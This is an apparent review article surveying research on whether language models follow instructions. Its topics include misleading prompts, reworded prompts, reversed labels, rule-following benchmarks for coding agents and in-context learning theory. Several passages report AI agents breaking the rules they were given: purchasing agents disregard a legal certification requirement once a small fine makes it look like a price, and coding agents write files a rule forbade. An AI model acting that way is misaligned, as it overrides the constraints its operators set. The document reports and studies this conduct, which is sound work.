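With the irrelevant template, people behaved much like the models. They saw a passage, a stray remark and a quoted sentence with a question mark, and most guessed they should judge whether the sentence was true according to the passage. Across all the irrelevant templates, people varied less than the models did. So good scores with irrelevant prompts, which were half of the original case against the models, are not evidence that a model handles instructions differently from a person. The researchers point out that entailment may be an unusually natural guess, so people might do worse with another task.

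People and models did respond differently to misleading prompts. People mostly did the task that the prompt named, while T0++, Flan-T5 and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5 tended to judge entailment anyway. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but it varied a lot between instructions, and on the instruction in the table it was as far from them as T0++. Scores for single instructions are unreliable. Each misleading instruction had only five items, and for the one in the table the entailment answer was always "yes", so a model that tends to say yes would also have scored 1. Scores across all ten misleading instructions are more reliable because the entailment answer was "no" for some of them.

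Some people also abandoned the instruction when the feedback contradicted it. In a small pilot study, undergraduates answered 32 items and learned after each one whether their answer was correct for entailment. A participant whose prompt asked about paraphrases soon realized the researchers wanted something else and switched to entailment. Of two participants given a prompt about grammar, one eventually found the hidden task and the other stayed confused. With so few people this is only suggestive, but it supports the objection to the 2021 results with examples, which is that it is reasonable to follow the correct answers when they disagree with the instruction.

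### Misleading and unrelated prompts on newer models

Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, seem to do better if they are large enough. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) ran a test much like the misleading-prompt test on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They told the models to choose a wrong option, for instance, and counted how often a model still gave the right one on questions it normally answered correctly. On reading-comprehension questions, this happened 95.7% of the time for the smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, and 4.2% of the time for the largest, with 27 billion. Small models in 2026 can therefore still behave as T0++ did in 2021, while the largest model tested mostly followed the instructions. There is more evidence on instructions that go against a model's default, including for larger systems.

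Irrelevant prompts can also work on recent models. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that raise a model's score despite having nothing to do with the task. One model wrote candidates about a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice, and a filter rejected any that contained words from the subject area. The researchers kept the five candidates that scored best, had the model write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. On seven benchmarks of mathematics, medicine and other subjects, the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 73.2% with the winning prompts, 68.0% with prompts that another program had optimised for each benchmark, and about 60% with the best general-purpose prompt. On three smaller models, the unrelated prompts came within about a point of the best alternative.

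This does not show that the models disregard meaning. The unrelated text was a system prompt, a message that a developer places ahead of the user's, and it still included an instruction to answer the user's question. The question made the task clear to the model, much as it was clear to Webson's participants despite the stray remark. The prompts also came from a search, whereas Webson and Pavlick wrote theirs before they tested any model. Still, a high score after a careful instruction doesn't mean that the instruction's content produced it.

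Batorski and colleagues also found prompts that steered models towards particular outputs without asking for them. Some made models choose option A more often than the plain command "Always pick the first answer" did. This is limited evidence against commands, because the researchers had told the model that wrote the prompts to use themes of coming first, which hinted at the desired behaviour. The prompts were also selected from many candidates, while the command was a single untuned sentence.

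### Changing the wording but not the meaning

If models follow the meaning of a prompt, changing only the wording should make little difference. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks, using the original text, a version with synonyms in place of many words, and a version with rearranged sentences. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points and rearranged sentences by 1.64. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.7% with synonyms. The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence.

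However, some of the synonyms changed more than the wording. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Hierarchy of needs is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student might hesitate over the new version too. The other options had the same problem. "Expectancy-value", another theory, became "Anticipation-benefit". Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU than small ones. They may have memorised more phrases, but they may also have known more technical terms, which the synonyms replaced.

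Results on a second benchmark, SQuAD, suggest that lost terms explain a good part of the drop. Each SQuAD question is about a passage that contains the answer, and the researchers left the words of the answer unchanged. Synonyms lowered scores by 3.38 points and rearranged sentences by 2.72 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, so the two kinds of change had similar effects. However, Kostić and colleagues edited questions, passages and answer options, not instructions, so their results show how well models handle unfamiliar wording in general and bear only indirectly on whether a reworded instruction still works.

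Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, reworded the instructions and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to the way researchers score answers. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates, which differed in wording and in details such as whether letters or numbers marked the options. A common scoring method takes the option label with the highest probability as the next token to be the model's answer. A model that was about to write "The correct answer is B" can be marked wrong, because that response doesn't start with a label. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the full answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

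Human judges mostly agreed with the AI judge, but their verdicts also show some sensitivity to the template that isn't visible in the averages. Across samples from six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. For the other 27%, changing the template turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, at least once. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% of questions got the same verdict under every template. These changes largely cancel out in the average, so they matter less to someone comparing models than to a user who asks a question once.

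Rigid scoring can't explain every effect of wording on instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina phrased each of their requests in three ways. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for the opposite of the true sentiment of financial news, it gave the true sentiment 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three phrasings. A spread that wide is only possible if the model nearly always complied with one phrasing and mostly ignored another. The scoring allowed only two answers, "positive" and "negative", so the researchers couldn't have missed a right answer because of its form. The largest model in the same family, with 27 billion weights, complied more often and was much less affected by wording. It gave the true sentiment 2.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

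Other recent studies also found that instruction-tuned models are fragile. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 models on "cousin prompts", which differ in small details, and found that models often followed one version and failed another. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports similar trouble with instructions as simple as which labels to use for the answers. Webson and Pavlick's experiments likewise found that the answer words "yes" and "no" had a large effect.

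Even text that nobody would read as an instruction can affect what a model does. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's accuracy varied by up to 4% over a week in which the date in its hidden system prompt changed each day. The researchers couldn't set that date, so something else at OpenAI may have changed from day to day. They could set it for Llama 3.1, a smaller model, and found that the date mattered there too. Step-by-step reasoning made the effect larger, because the date influenced the first words of the reasoning and the later steps built on them.

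### Carrying out a new task at the first attempt

People often perform a task correctly the first time, after a single explanation. Psychologists call this rapid instructed task learning. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, compares it with instruction tuning. This is a position paper with no new experiments, and it relies mainly on a 2013 article by Cole, Laurent and Stocco for evidence on human performance. In the laboratory, people who are told an arbitrary rule linking new symbols to responses can apply it immediately and with high accuracy. Macaques often need many rewarded trials to learn even simple pairings. Kanzi, a bonobo that researchers had taught some English, carried out dozens of simple requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles", but only about as well as a toddler.

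Kumar argues that evolution gave people a bias towards treating language as a guide to action, much as instruction tuning gives one to a model. Part of the evidence is that children copy even the pointless steps in an adult's demonstration, while chimpanzees skip them. Dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, which suggests that selection can produce a bias of this kind. But none of this shows that people have a specific adaptation for following instructions, because general intelligence and years of practice with language might produce the same behaviour. Kumar offers a testable prediction that briefly disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex while someone hears an instruction should impair new tasks more than well-practised ones.

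The analogy is also questionable for the models. Kumar takes their success on unseen tasks as a sign that they understand the instruction, but T0++ had never trained on entailment and still scored 78% on it when the prompt asked about grammar. Kumar proposes giving people and instruction-tuned models the same new tasks to see where they differ. Webson and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, although adults are already familiar with judging whether a statement fits a passage. Stating an arbitrary rule, such as "answer 'cat' if the sentence follows and 'dog' if it doesn't", and checking the first answer would match the laboratory experiments more closely. Webson and Pavlick's templates never stated that rule, so their models had to infer it from training items, which is closer to how the macaques learned.

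## Do models follow instructions that go against their defaults?

A coding assistant told to run the tests before it reports a bug as fixed might have run them without the instruction. A model that ignores every rule could therefore score well on a benchmark of sensible rules if its default behavior happens to match them. To avoid this problem, researchers have tested instructions that oppose the model's default.

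### Reversed answers

The easiest default to contradict in an instruction is the usual name for an answer. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) had models sort texts from nine datasets into two classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The instruction specified which word to use for each class, and the prompt contained no examples. The words were natural, arbitrary ("foo" for a favourable review and "bar" for an unfavourable one) or reversed ("negative" for a favourable review).

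The version with arbitrary words stated the rule explicitly, which Webson and Pavlick's prompts with "cat" and "dog" did not. Small models did worse with "foo" and "bar" than with natural words, but GPT-4 and OpenAI's other strong models did almost equally well with both. So by 2023 the best models could apply an arbitrary rule at the first attempt. Reversed labels were much harder, and GPT-4 averaged about 50% with them, no better than random guessing.

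GPT-4's average near 50% came from following the instruction nearly every time on some datasets and hardly ever on others, not from guessing. Reversing the labels lowered its accuracy by only 5 points on one set of film reviews but by 99 on one set of entailment questions. A 99-point drop means that GPT-4 was almost always right with the ordinary labels and kept giving them after the reversal. Li and colleagues suspect that reversing the answer is harder for entailment because entailment takes more reasoning than judging a review. When they told GPT-4 to think step by step, it did much better on entailment, but on average it still scored 24.3 points lower than with the ordinary labels.

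Farajidizaji and Raina's experiments on Qwen3.5 come closest to a current version of this test. Each cell in the table gives the model's accuracy under the normal instruction, followed by its failure rate. The failure rate is the share of questions answered correctly under the normal instruction on which the model still gave the same answer under the changed instruction. Both figures are averages over three wordings.

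| Weights | Science questions: pick a wrong option | Short informal texts: give the opposite sentiment | Arithmetic problems: give twice the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 65% / 80% | 88% / 96% | 9% / 61% |
| 2 billion | 80% / 92% | 90% / 90% | 6% / 22% |
| 4 billion | 92% / 36% | 90% / 29% | 48% / 20% |
| 9 billion | 95% / 20% | 89% / 20% | 78% / 5% |
| 27 billion | 98% / 0.5% | 90% / 3% | 97% / 18% |

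The sentiment results are the clearest. Accuracy hardly changes with model size, but the failure rate falls from 96% to 3% as models get larger. The smallest model could recognise sentiment, but it almost always gave the true sentiment when the instruction asked for the opposite.

The other two columns are harder to interpret. A model choosing at random among four options would pick the right one 25% of the time, so the 9-billion-weight model's 20% on science questions is weak evidence that it followed the instruction consistently. The largest model's 0.5% is too low to be luck. In arithmetic, the smallest model solved only about 16 of the 180 problems under the normal instruction, so its failure rate is based on very few cases. The measure also counts any number other than the original answer as compliance, even if the model doubled it incorrectly. The largest model failed more often on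 these problems than the next largest, so a larger model doesn't always comply more often.

Farajidizaji and Raina switched off extended reasoning, so the models had to answer immediately. They also didn't test entailment, where GPT-4 failed. Still, a 2026 model with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, can reliably reverse a familiar answer on several tasks.

### Formal rules that contradict training

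Reversing a label changes only the last step of a task. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of most of the operators in a small programming language. They gave 11 models a program and formal rules defining each symbol, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swap familiar meanings, so "+" subtracts, "<" means "greater than", and "x = 5 + 2" sets x to 3. In another, the rules give the ordinary meanings to letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. A model has to use the rules in both versions, but only the swapped version goes against a default.

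The table shows the share of 162 short programs, all written by people, for which some of the models gave the right final values.

| Model | Ordinary rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek's DS-Qwen 32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

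Most models did far worse with swapped meanings than with unfamiliar symbols. They matched the rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so the notation wasn't the main obstacle. They seem to have interpreted the rule for "+" correctly but gone back to adding while working through the program.

How a rule is written can matter as much as whether it opposes a default. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two formal notations, and the table shows results for only one of them. With that notation, Alibaba's QwQ 32B got 71% of the programs with swapped meanings right. With the other, which breaks each calculation into smaller steps, it got 7%, although the symbols had the same new meanings.

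The paper's title is too general for these results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 3 points lower with swapped rules on short programs. On machine-generated programs of about 800 lines, however, it scored 69% with ordinary rules and 26% with swapped ones. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well models from late 2026 would do.

Older models have less trouble when the changed rules are simple and in plain English. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the commentary of a football penalty shoot-out and asked who had won. In some versions a team scored by missing the net, or the team with the fewest points won. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and one from Nvidia, were right in all 100 games under each of seven sets of rules. Among the others, a cheaper group's average fell from 98.8% with ordinary rules to 95.6% when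 misses scored, and a more expensive group's fell from 93.7% to 84.6%. Google's Gemma-2-27B did worst, falling from 81% to 48%. Most of these models could set aside what they had learned about scoring in football, so the failures on programs are probably due in part to the formal notation and the number of symbols that changed at once.

Albright and colleagues also tried adding three solved games to the prompt, and average accuracy across all models and rules fell from 94.6% to 81.8%. But they drew the games for this condition, including the one the model had to judge, from the half that models had found harder, so the examples may not have caused the drop.

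### Rules for coding agents

People rarely ask a model to call a good film bad, but they do give standing rules to coding agents, which are models that read a project's files, edit them and run commands. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) based a library of 642 rules on a survey of instruction files in public software projects, adding rules of kinds that were scarce. They then built 60 multi-turn coding jobs, such as fixing a bug or writing a test, and inserted 25 to 35 rules into each. The rules appeared where working agents find them, such as the system prompt, a project file or a tool description. Twelve models did every job three times, for 2,160 runs in total, which produced verdicts on 256 different rules.

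To find out what models do by default, Huang and colleagues reran the tasks with the rule in question left out, using nine model builds. When at least five of the nine behaved alike, that settled the label. If most of them broke the rule when nobody had asked for it, the rule counted as "against-prior", meaning that it opposes the default. For a model a, the against-prior accuracy is

AP-Acc(a) = against-prior verdicts that a passed / against-prior verdicts that a passed or failed

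Each verdict covers one rule in one run. If the model had no chance to follow or break a rule in a run, that rule doesn't count in that run. Overall accuracy is the same fraction, calculated across all rules.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Against-prior accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
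| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

(Huang and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.)

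Every model did worse on rules that oppose the default, and the printed gap understates the difference, because overall accuracy already includes those rules. Take Claude Opus 4.7. Against-prior rules account for about 52% of all the verdicts in the study. If the share is the same for this model, its accuracy x on the remaining rules follows from

0.52 × 78.6 + 0.48 × x = 85.9

which gives an x of about 94. So Opus 4.7 broke roughly 6% of the rules that agreed with the default or were neutral, and 21% of the rules that opposed it.

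The gap suggests that ordinary scores include credit for rules that models' defaults already satisfy, and that the amount varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 3.4 points behind Opus 4.7 overall but nearly level with it on rules that go against the default. Even the weakest model followed about two thirds of those rules. This counts against the pattern-matching claim, because a system that kept to its defaults whatever the prompt asked should have broken most of them.

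A second possible reason for the gap is that some rules are too hard for models to follow at all. Models would break such a rule with or without the instruction, so it would count as against-prior even if no default overpowered the instruction.

### How far to trust the scores

Only 44.1% of the against-prior verdicts have labels from the reruns. Another 46.5% have labels from earlier curation, and the rest have labels of unknown origin. When Huang and colleagues used only labels from the reruns, the average gap rose from 5.8 points to 11.8, so the weaker labels probably make the effect look smaller than it is.

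The reliability of the verdicts is a bigger concern. A majority of three votes decided each verdict, and GPT-5.2 was a judge in 86.8% of them. In an earlier check of a similar set-up, automatic verdicts matched human ones 69% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two judges agreed on 62% of 116 clear verdicts, not much more than would be expected by chance. Individual models' pass rates changed by up to 40 points in that small sample. A figure such as 78.6% therefore depends heavily on the judge.

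The direction of the gap doesn't seem to depend on how the rules were checked. On the minority of rules that a program alone could check, for instance by searching the output for a pattern, the gap averaged 13.1 points and was again positive for all 12 models. The order of the models is much less certain. A model's score on the same job varied by an average of 15.6 points across the three rounds, more than the difference between the first and last models in the table. Huang and colleagues also chose the 60 jobs from 80 candidates partly because they separated the models well, so the set isn't a random sample of coding work.

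In a smaller study outside coding, with 40 cases in areas such as customer support and legal compliance, the same 12 models followed between 65.8% and 84.8% of the rules, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. The researchers didn't separate out the rules that opposed defaults, so coincidence may have raised these scores too.

### Which rules fail most

In the coding jobs, models broke rules about the form of the output most often. They followed 70.9% of these rules, compared with 76.0% of rules about workflow and 82.6% of rules about quantities. For example, one agent wrote its final message in the language of the surrounding files, although a rule specified a different one. Two agents wrote an extra documentation file that a rule had forbidden.

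Models followed 76.0% of outright commands and prohibitions but 90.6% of rules phrased as preferences. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to defaults, probably correctly: a preference often matches what the model would do anyway, while a command often requires something else. The lower rate may therefore not mean that commands work badly.

In the coding jobs, prohibitions as a group were no harder for models to follow than demands. Models broke 20.8% of the rules that forbid an action or set a maximum, and 23.8% of the rules that require an action or set a minimum. Most failures were omissions, but only because most rules asked for an action. Users tend to think models are particularly bad at following prohibitions, and GPT-2 did break many of them.

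A ban on a particular word may be different. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of France and forbidding the word "Paris". In its experiments, models used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the pull towards it was weak and in 44% when it was strong. A strong default could produce this pattern even if the instruction didn't contain the word "not". The paper also reports that naming a word can make it more likely to appear, an effect called priming, but usually doesn't. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) is weaker evidence on the same question because it measures the probability of the forbidden word rather than its use in finished answers. Neither study supports avoiding prohibitions in general, but it makes sense to be careful with them when the rest of the prompt makes the forbidden word the obvious answer.

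### The same rule as a command, a fact or a price

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) kept the subject of a rule fixed and changed how the prompt presented it. Twelve models, acting as a company's purchasing assistant and told to keep costs down, chose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days. The cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, took seven days and had a lower quality rating, so a model had reason to choose it only if a rule required the certificate.

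When the system prompt said that a new regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials. When it said only that the state had passed an environmental regulation covering such purchases, the rates ranged from 19% to 100%. That drop is reasonable, since the weaker statement contains no instruction.

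Surprisingly, adding a small penalty to the command made some models less likely to follow it. When the prompt included an unlikely audit and a fine of $2,400, equal to the price difference between the two suppliers, five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres in which a fine for late pickups led to more of them, because parents treated it as a price.

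These are failures to follow the rule, since a low fine doesn't cancel a legal requirement, but the models seem to have noticed the rule. Across all the experiments, which also included pressure from managers and colleagues, the models mentioned it in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its choice. Even so, a model that weighs a fine against a saving is responding to the content of the prompt, and the command alone was enough to make most of the models act against a strong financial incentive.

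### Newer models

In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and other successors to models in Harness-IF. The models had to carry out tasks across simulated versions of 35 online services, such as Gmail and Slack. In 196 of the tasks, the models also had to follow instructions to depart from their usual behaviour, for example by taking steps in a certain order or using a set format for the final message.

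In 30.6% of the failed attempts at these tasks, the model achieved the right result and sent an acceptable final report but broke one of the extra instructions. The small Qwen models showed the same gap between ability and instruction following on much easier tasks.

How often models broke instructions depended on both the kind of instruction and the model. GPT-6 Astra violated only 1.1% of the requirements on when to ask the user for clarification and when to go ahead without it. Gemini 3.8 Flash violated 1.8% of those on the order of actions. For instructions about procedure, such as avoiding unnecessary tool calls, the lowest violation rate was 10.0%, by GLM 5.2. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest violation rate in all nine categories.

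These rates don't show whether models have improved since Harness-IF, because the task writers picked instructions that made a strong model fail at something it could otherwise do, which makes them harder than typical instructions. The writers also didn't rerun each task without the instruction to measure the default. An AI judge again decided whether a model had followed each instruction, but its verdicts are more dependable than those in Harness-IF because human reviewers agreed with every one in the sample they checked. On average, instructions about the content and presentation of the response were among the three kinds that models broke most often, which fits the poor results for output rules in the coding jobs.

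## What does a model learn from examples in a prompt?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) distinguished four parts of an example that could help a model infer the task. The prompt "dog → Hund, house → Haus, bread → Brot, cat →" shows the range of inputs (everyday English nouns), the set of possible answers (German nouns), the format (a word, an arrow, a word) and the link between input and answer (the second word translates the first). In 2022, models often did nearly as well when inputs and answers were paired at random, although most people who write examples probably think the link is what the examples teach.

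### Random answers

Min and colleagues gave six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, prompts with 16 solved examples. The tasks came from 26 datasets in which the model picks from a short list of answers, for instance whether two sentences mean the same. The researchers then replaced each answer in the examples with a random one from the list. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. (They ran GPT-3 on only six of the datasets.)

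The other three parts mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. Examples helped little or not at all when the prompt lost the paired format and listed only inputs or only answers.

Min and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned in pretraining to link favourable reviews with words like "positive", which often appear near them. The examples mainly showed the kind of text involved and the possible answers. This supports the selection version of the pattern-matching claim, and the researchers suspected that instructions work in the same way.

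But random answers are a milder test than wrong ones. With two possible answers, a random one is right half the time, so random answers remove the correct link between inputs and answers without replacing it with a wrong one. When every answer was wrong, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) examined 17 classification datasets one by one and fitted a line to the results for each:

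accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × percentage of examples with the correct answer

The slope β₁ is how many points of accuracy a model loses for each percentage-point drop in the share of examples with correct answers. It averaged 0.309. At that rate, random answers in the examples for a two-option task would lower accuracy by about 15 points, far more than Min and colleagues found. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 for a hate-speech dataset, on which GPT-J's accuracy differed by about 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong examples. Low slopes came mainly from tasks that the models could barely do even with correct examples, so the models had little accuracy to lose.

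Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring method. The usual method scores each answer by its probability given the input. Min and colleagues also used a "channel" method, which scores each answer by the probability of the input given that answer. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that wrong answers in the examples do less harm with the channel method.

### Reversed and arbitrary answers

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples in which every label was reversed, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative". It scored their answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the examples should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with reversed ones. Small models hardly changed their answers, and GPT-3 fell to about the level of guessing but no further.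 *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with reversed labels.

Lu and colleagues also labelled the two classes "foo" and "bar" without explaining the words. Only the examples show which word belongs to which class, so a model that doesn't learn the link between inputs and labels should score around chance. Replacing ordinary labels with these words reduced accuracy a little in large models and a lot in small ones. On one entailment dataset, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights scored around chance, but the 540-billion-weight version scored well above it. Large models can therefore learn the link from examples, even though they often don't need to.

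Instruction tuning had mixed effects. The tuned version of the smallest PaLM beat the untuned one by 9.6 points with arbitrary words. But when the answers were reversed, no tuned PaLM followed the examples often enough to score below chance, while an untuned one scored as low as 31%. Tuning seems to have made the models rely more on the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative". Other kinds of tuning may not have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and still followed the reversed examples.

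### Choosing among known tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains how examples could work without teaching a model anything new. To predict how a document continues, a model has to infer what sort of document it is. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. When GPT-3 is given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", it assigns the highest probability to "Polish", because the examples suggest that a nationality comes next.

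On this account, a model's prediction is an average of what it would predict under each task it knows, weighted by how probable the task is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks. Examples change the weights, and for any two tasks A and B, Bayes' rule says how:

posterior odds = prior odds × the product of likelihood ratios

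P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = P(A) / P(B) × P(e₁ | A) / P(e₁ | B) × … × P(eₙ | A) / P(eₙ | B)

The prior odds are how many times more probable A is than B before the model sees any examples. Each likelihood ratio is how many times more probable one example, e, is if the task is A. (The simple product assumes that the examples are independent once the task is fixed.)

Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities, and the task could be "name the capital" or "name the largest city". The probabilities below are invented. The model initially assigns "name the capital" twice the probability of "name the largest city".

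| Example | Probability if the task is "capital" | Probability if the task is "largest city" | Likelihood ratio | Odds for "capital" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 2 to 1 |
| France → Paris | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Japan → Tokyo | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Australia → Canberra | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 190 to 1 |

Paris and Tokyo are both capitals and largest cities, so the first two examples don't change the odds, and neither would a hundred more like them. If the next input were Brazil, the model would give the capital, Brasília, a probability of about two thirds and the largest city, São Paulo, about one third. Canberra is a capital but much smaller than Sydney, so after that example the probability that the task is "capital" is above 99%, and the model would almost certainly answer Brasília.

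Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, a model of this kind identifies the right task. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, that the training documents come from a simple random process, and that the task is one of those underlying the training documents. Prompts also join examples in ways that ordinary writing rarely does, such as following "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi". Each join adds noise, so the examples must provide enough information about the task to outweigh it. Longer examples help because every word in the input is also evidence about the task. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the inputs matter even when the answers are random.

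The formula can also explain the experiments with wrong answers. Suppose each correct answer favours the ordinary link over the reversed one by 9 to 1, and each wrong answer favours the reversed link by the same ratio. Sixteen random answers, eight right and eight wrong, multiply the odds by 9⁸ × (1/9)⁸ = 1, so the model keeps its default. Lu and colleagues' 32 reversed answers multiply the odds by 9³² in favour of the reversed link, which should overcome almost any default. The large models did adopt the reversed link. The small ones may have had an extremely strong default, or they may have made little use of each example.

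*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) likewise describes models' adaptation to reversed and arbitrary labels as Bayesian updating, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account from toy models to large ones. But a theorist who is free to choose the prior odds can explain both a model that follows reversed examples and one that ignores them, so the label experiments are compatible with the Bayesian account but hardly test it.

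### Running a learning procedure

The main rival account is that a model runs a learning procedure over the examples as it reads them, although its weights stay the same. Take the prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →". A simple learner might assume that the answer is w times the input, start with w = 0, and correct w by gradient descent, the method that developers use to train neural networks:

new w = old w + step size × the sum over examples of (answer − old w × input) × input

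The first example contributes 3 × 1 and the second 6 × 2, for a total of 15. With a step size of 0.2, the new w is 3 and the prediction for 4 is 12. The learner doesn't need to have been trained on "multiply by three" before.

*The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) presents both accounts and cites theoretical work showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out gradient-based learning of this kind. This work does not show that language models actually learn this way. As Lu and colleagues note, the evidence comes from transformers in simple settings, without any training on language.

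The two accounts predict different behaviour on tasks absent from training. A model that only chooses among known tasks should use the nearest one, while one that learns from the examples should fit the new task. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Raventós and colleagues that found both behaviours. Transformers trained on a small variety of tasks behaved like a Bayesian choosing among them. Those trained on a wider variety behaved like ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, which also works for lines the model has never seen.

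This difference is less sharp than it looks. Ridge regression gives the same predictions as a Bayesian who starts out thinking that any line is possible but flatter ones are more likely. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, also describes transformers that matched a Bayesian predictor on kinds of function absent from their training. So the disagreement is largely about how wide a range of tasks a model can consider. For language models, Lu and colleagues have some evidence that the range is wide. The largest models they tested could do linear classification with arbitrary labels, where a weighted sum of numbers decides between "foo" and "bar". The training text is unlikely to have contained the same rule with the same weights, which counts against the strict version of the pattern-matching claim, that a model only selects among tasks it learned in training.

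### Correct examples that lower accuracy

On either account, a correct example can mislead a model if it also fits a rule the user doesn't want. Qiu and colleagues tested this by editing short film reviews to change their sentiment and updating the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). Each prompt had 32 correct examples, each accompanied by a statement that the task was sentiment analysis. In a control condition, they replaced the reviews with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east." The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews, averaged over 100 runs for the prompts with examples.

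| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | Edited examples | Neutral statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
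| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

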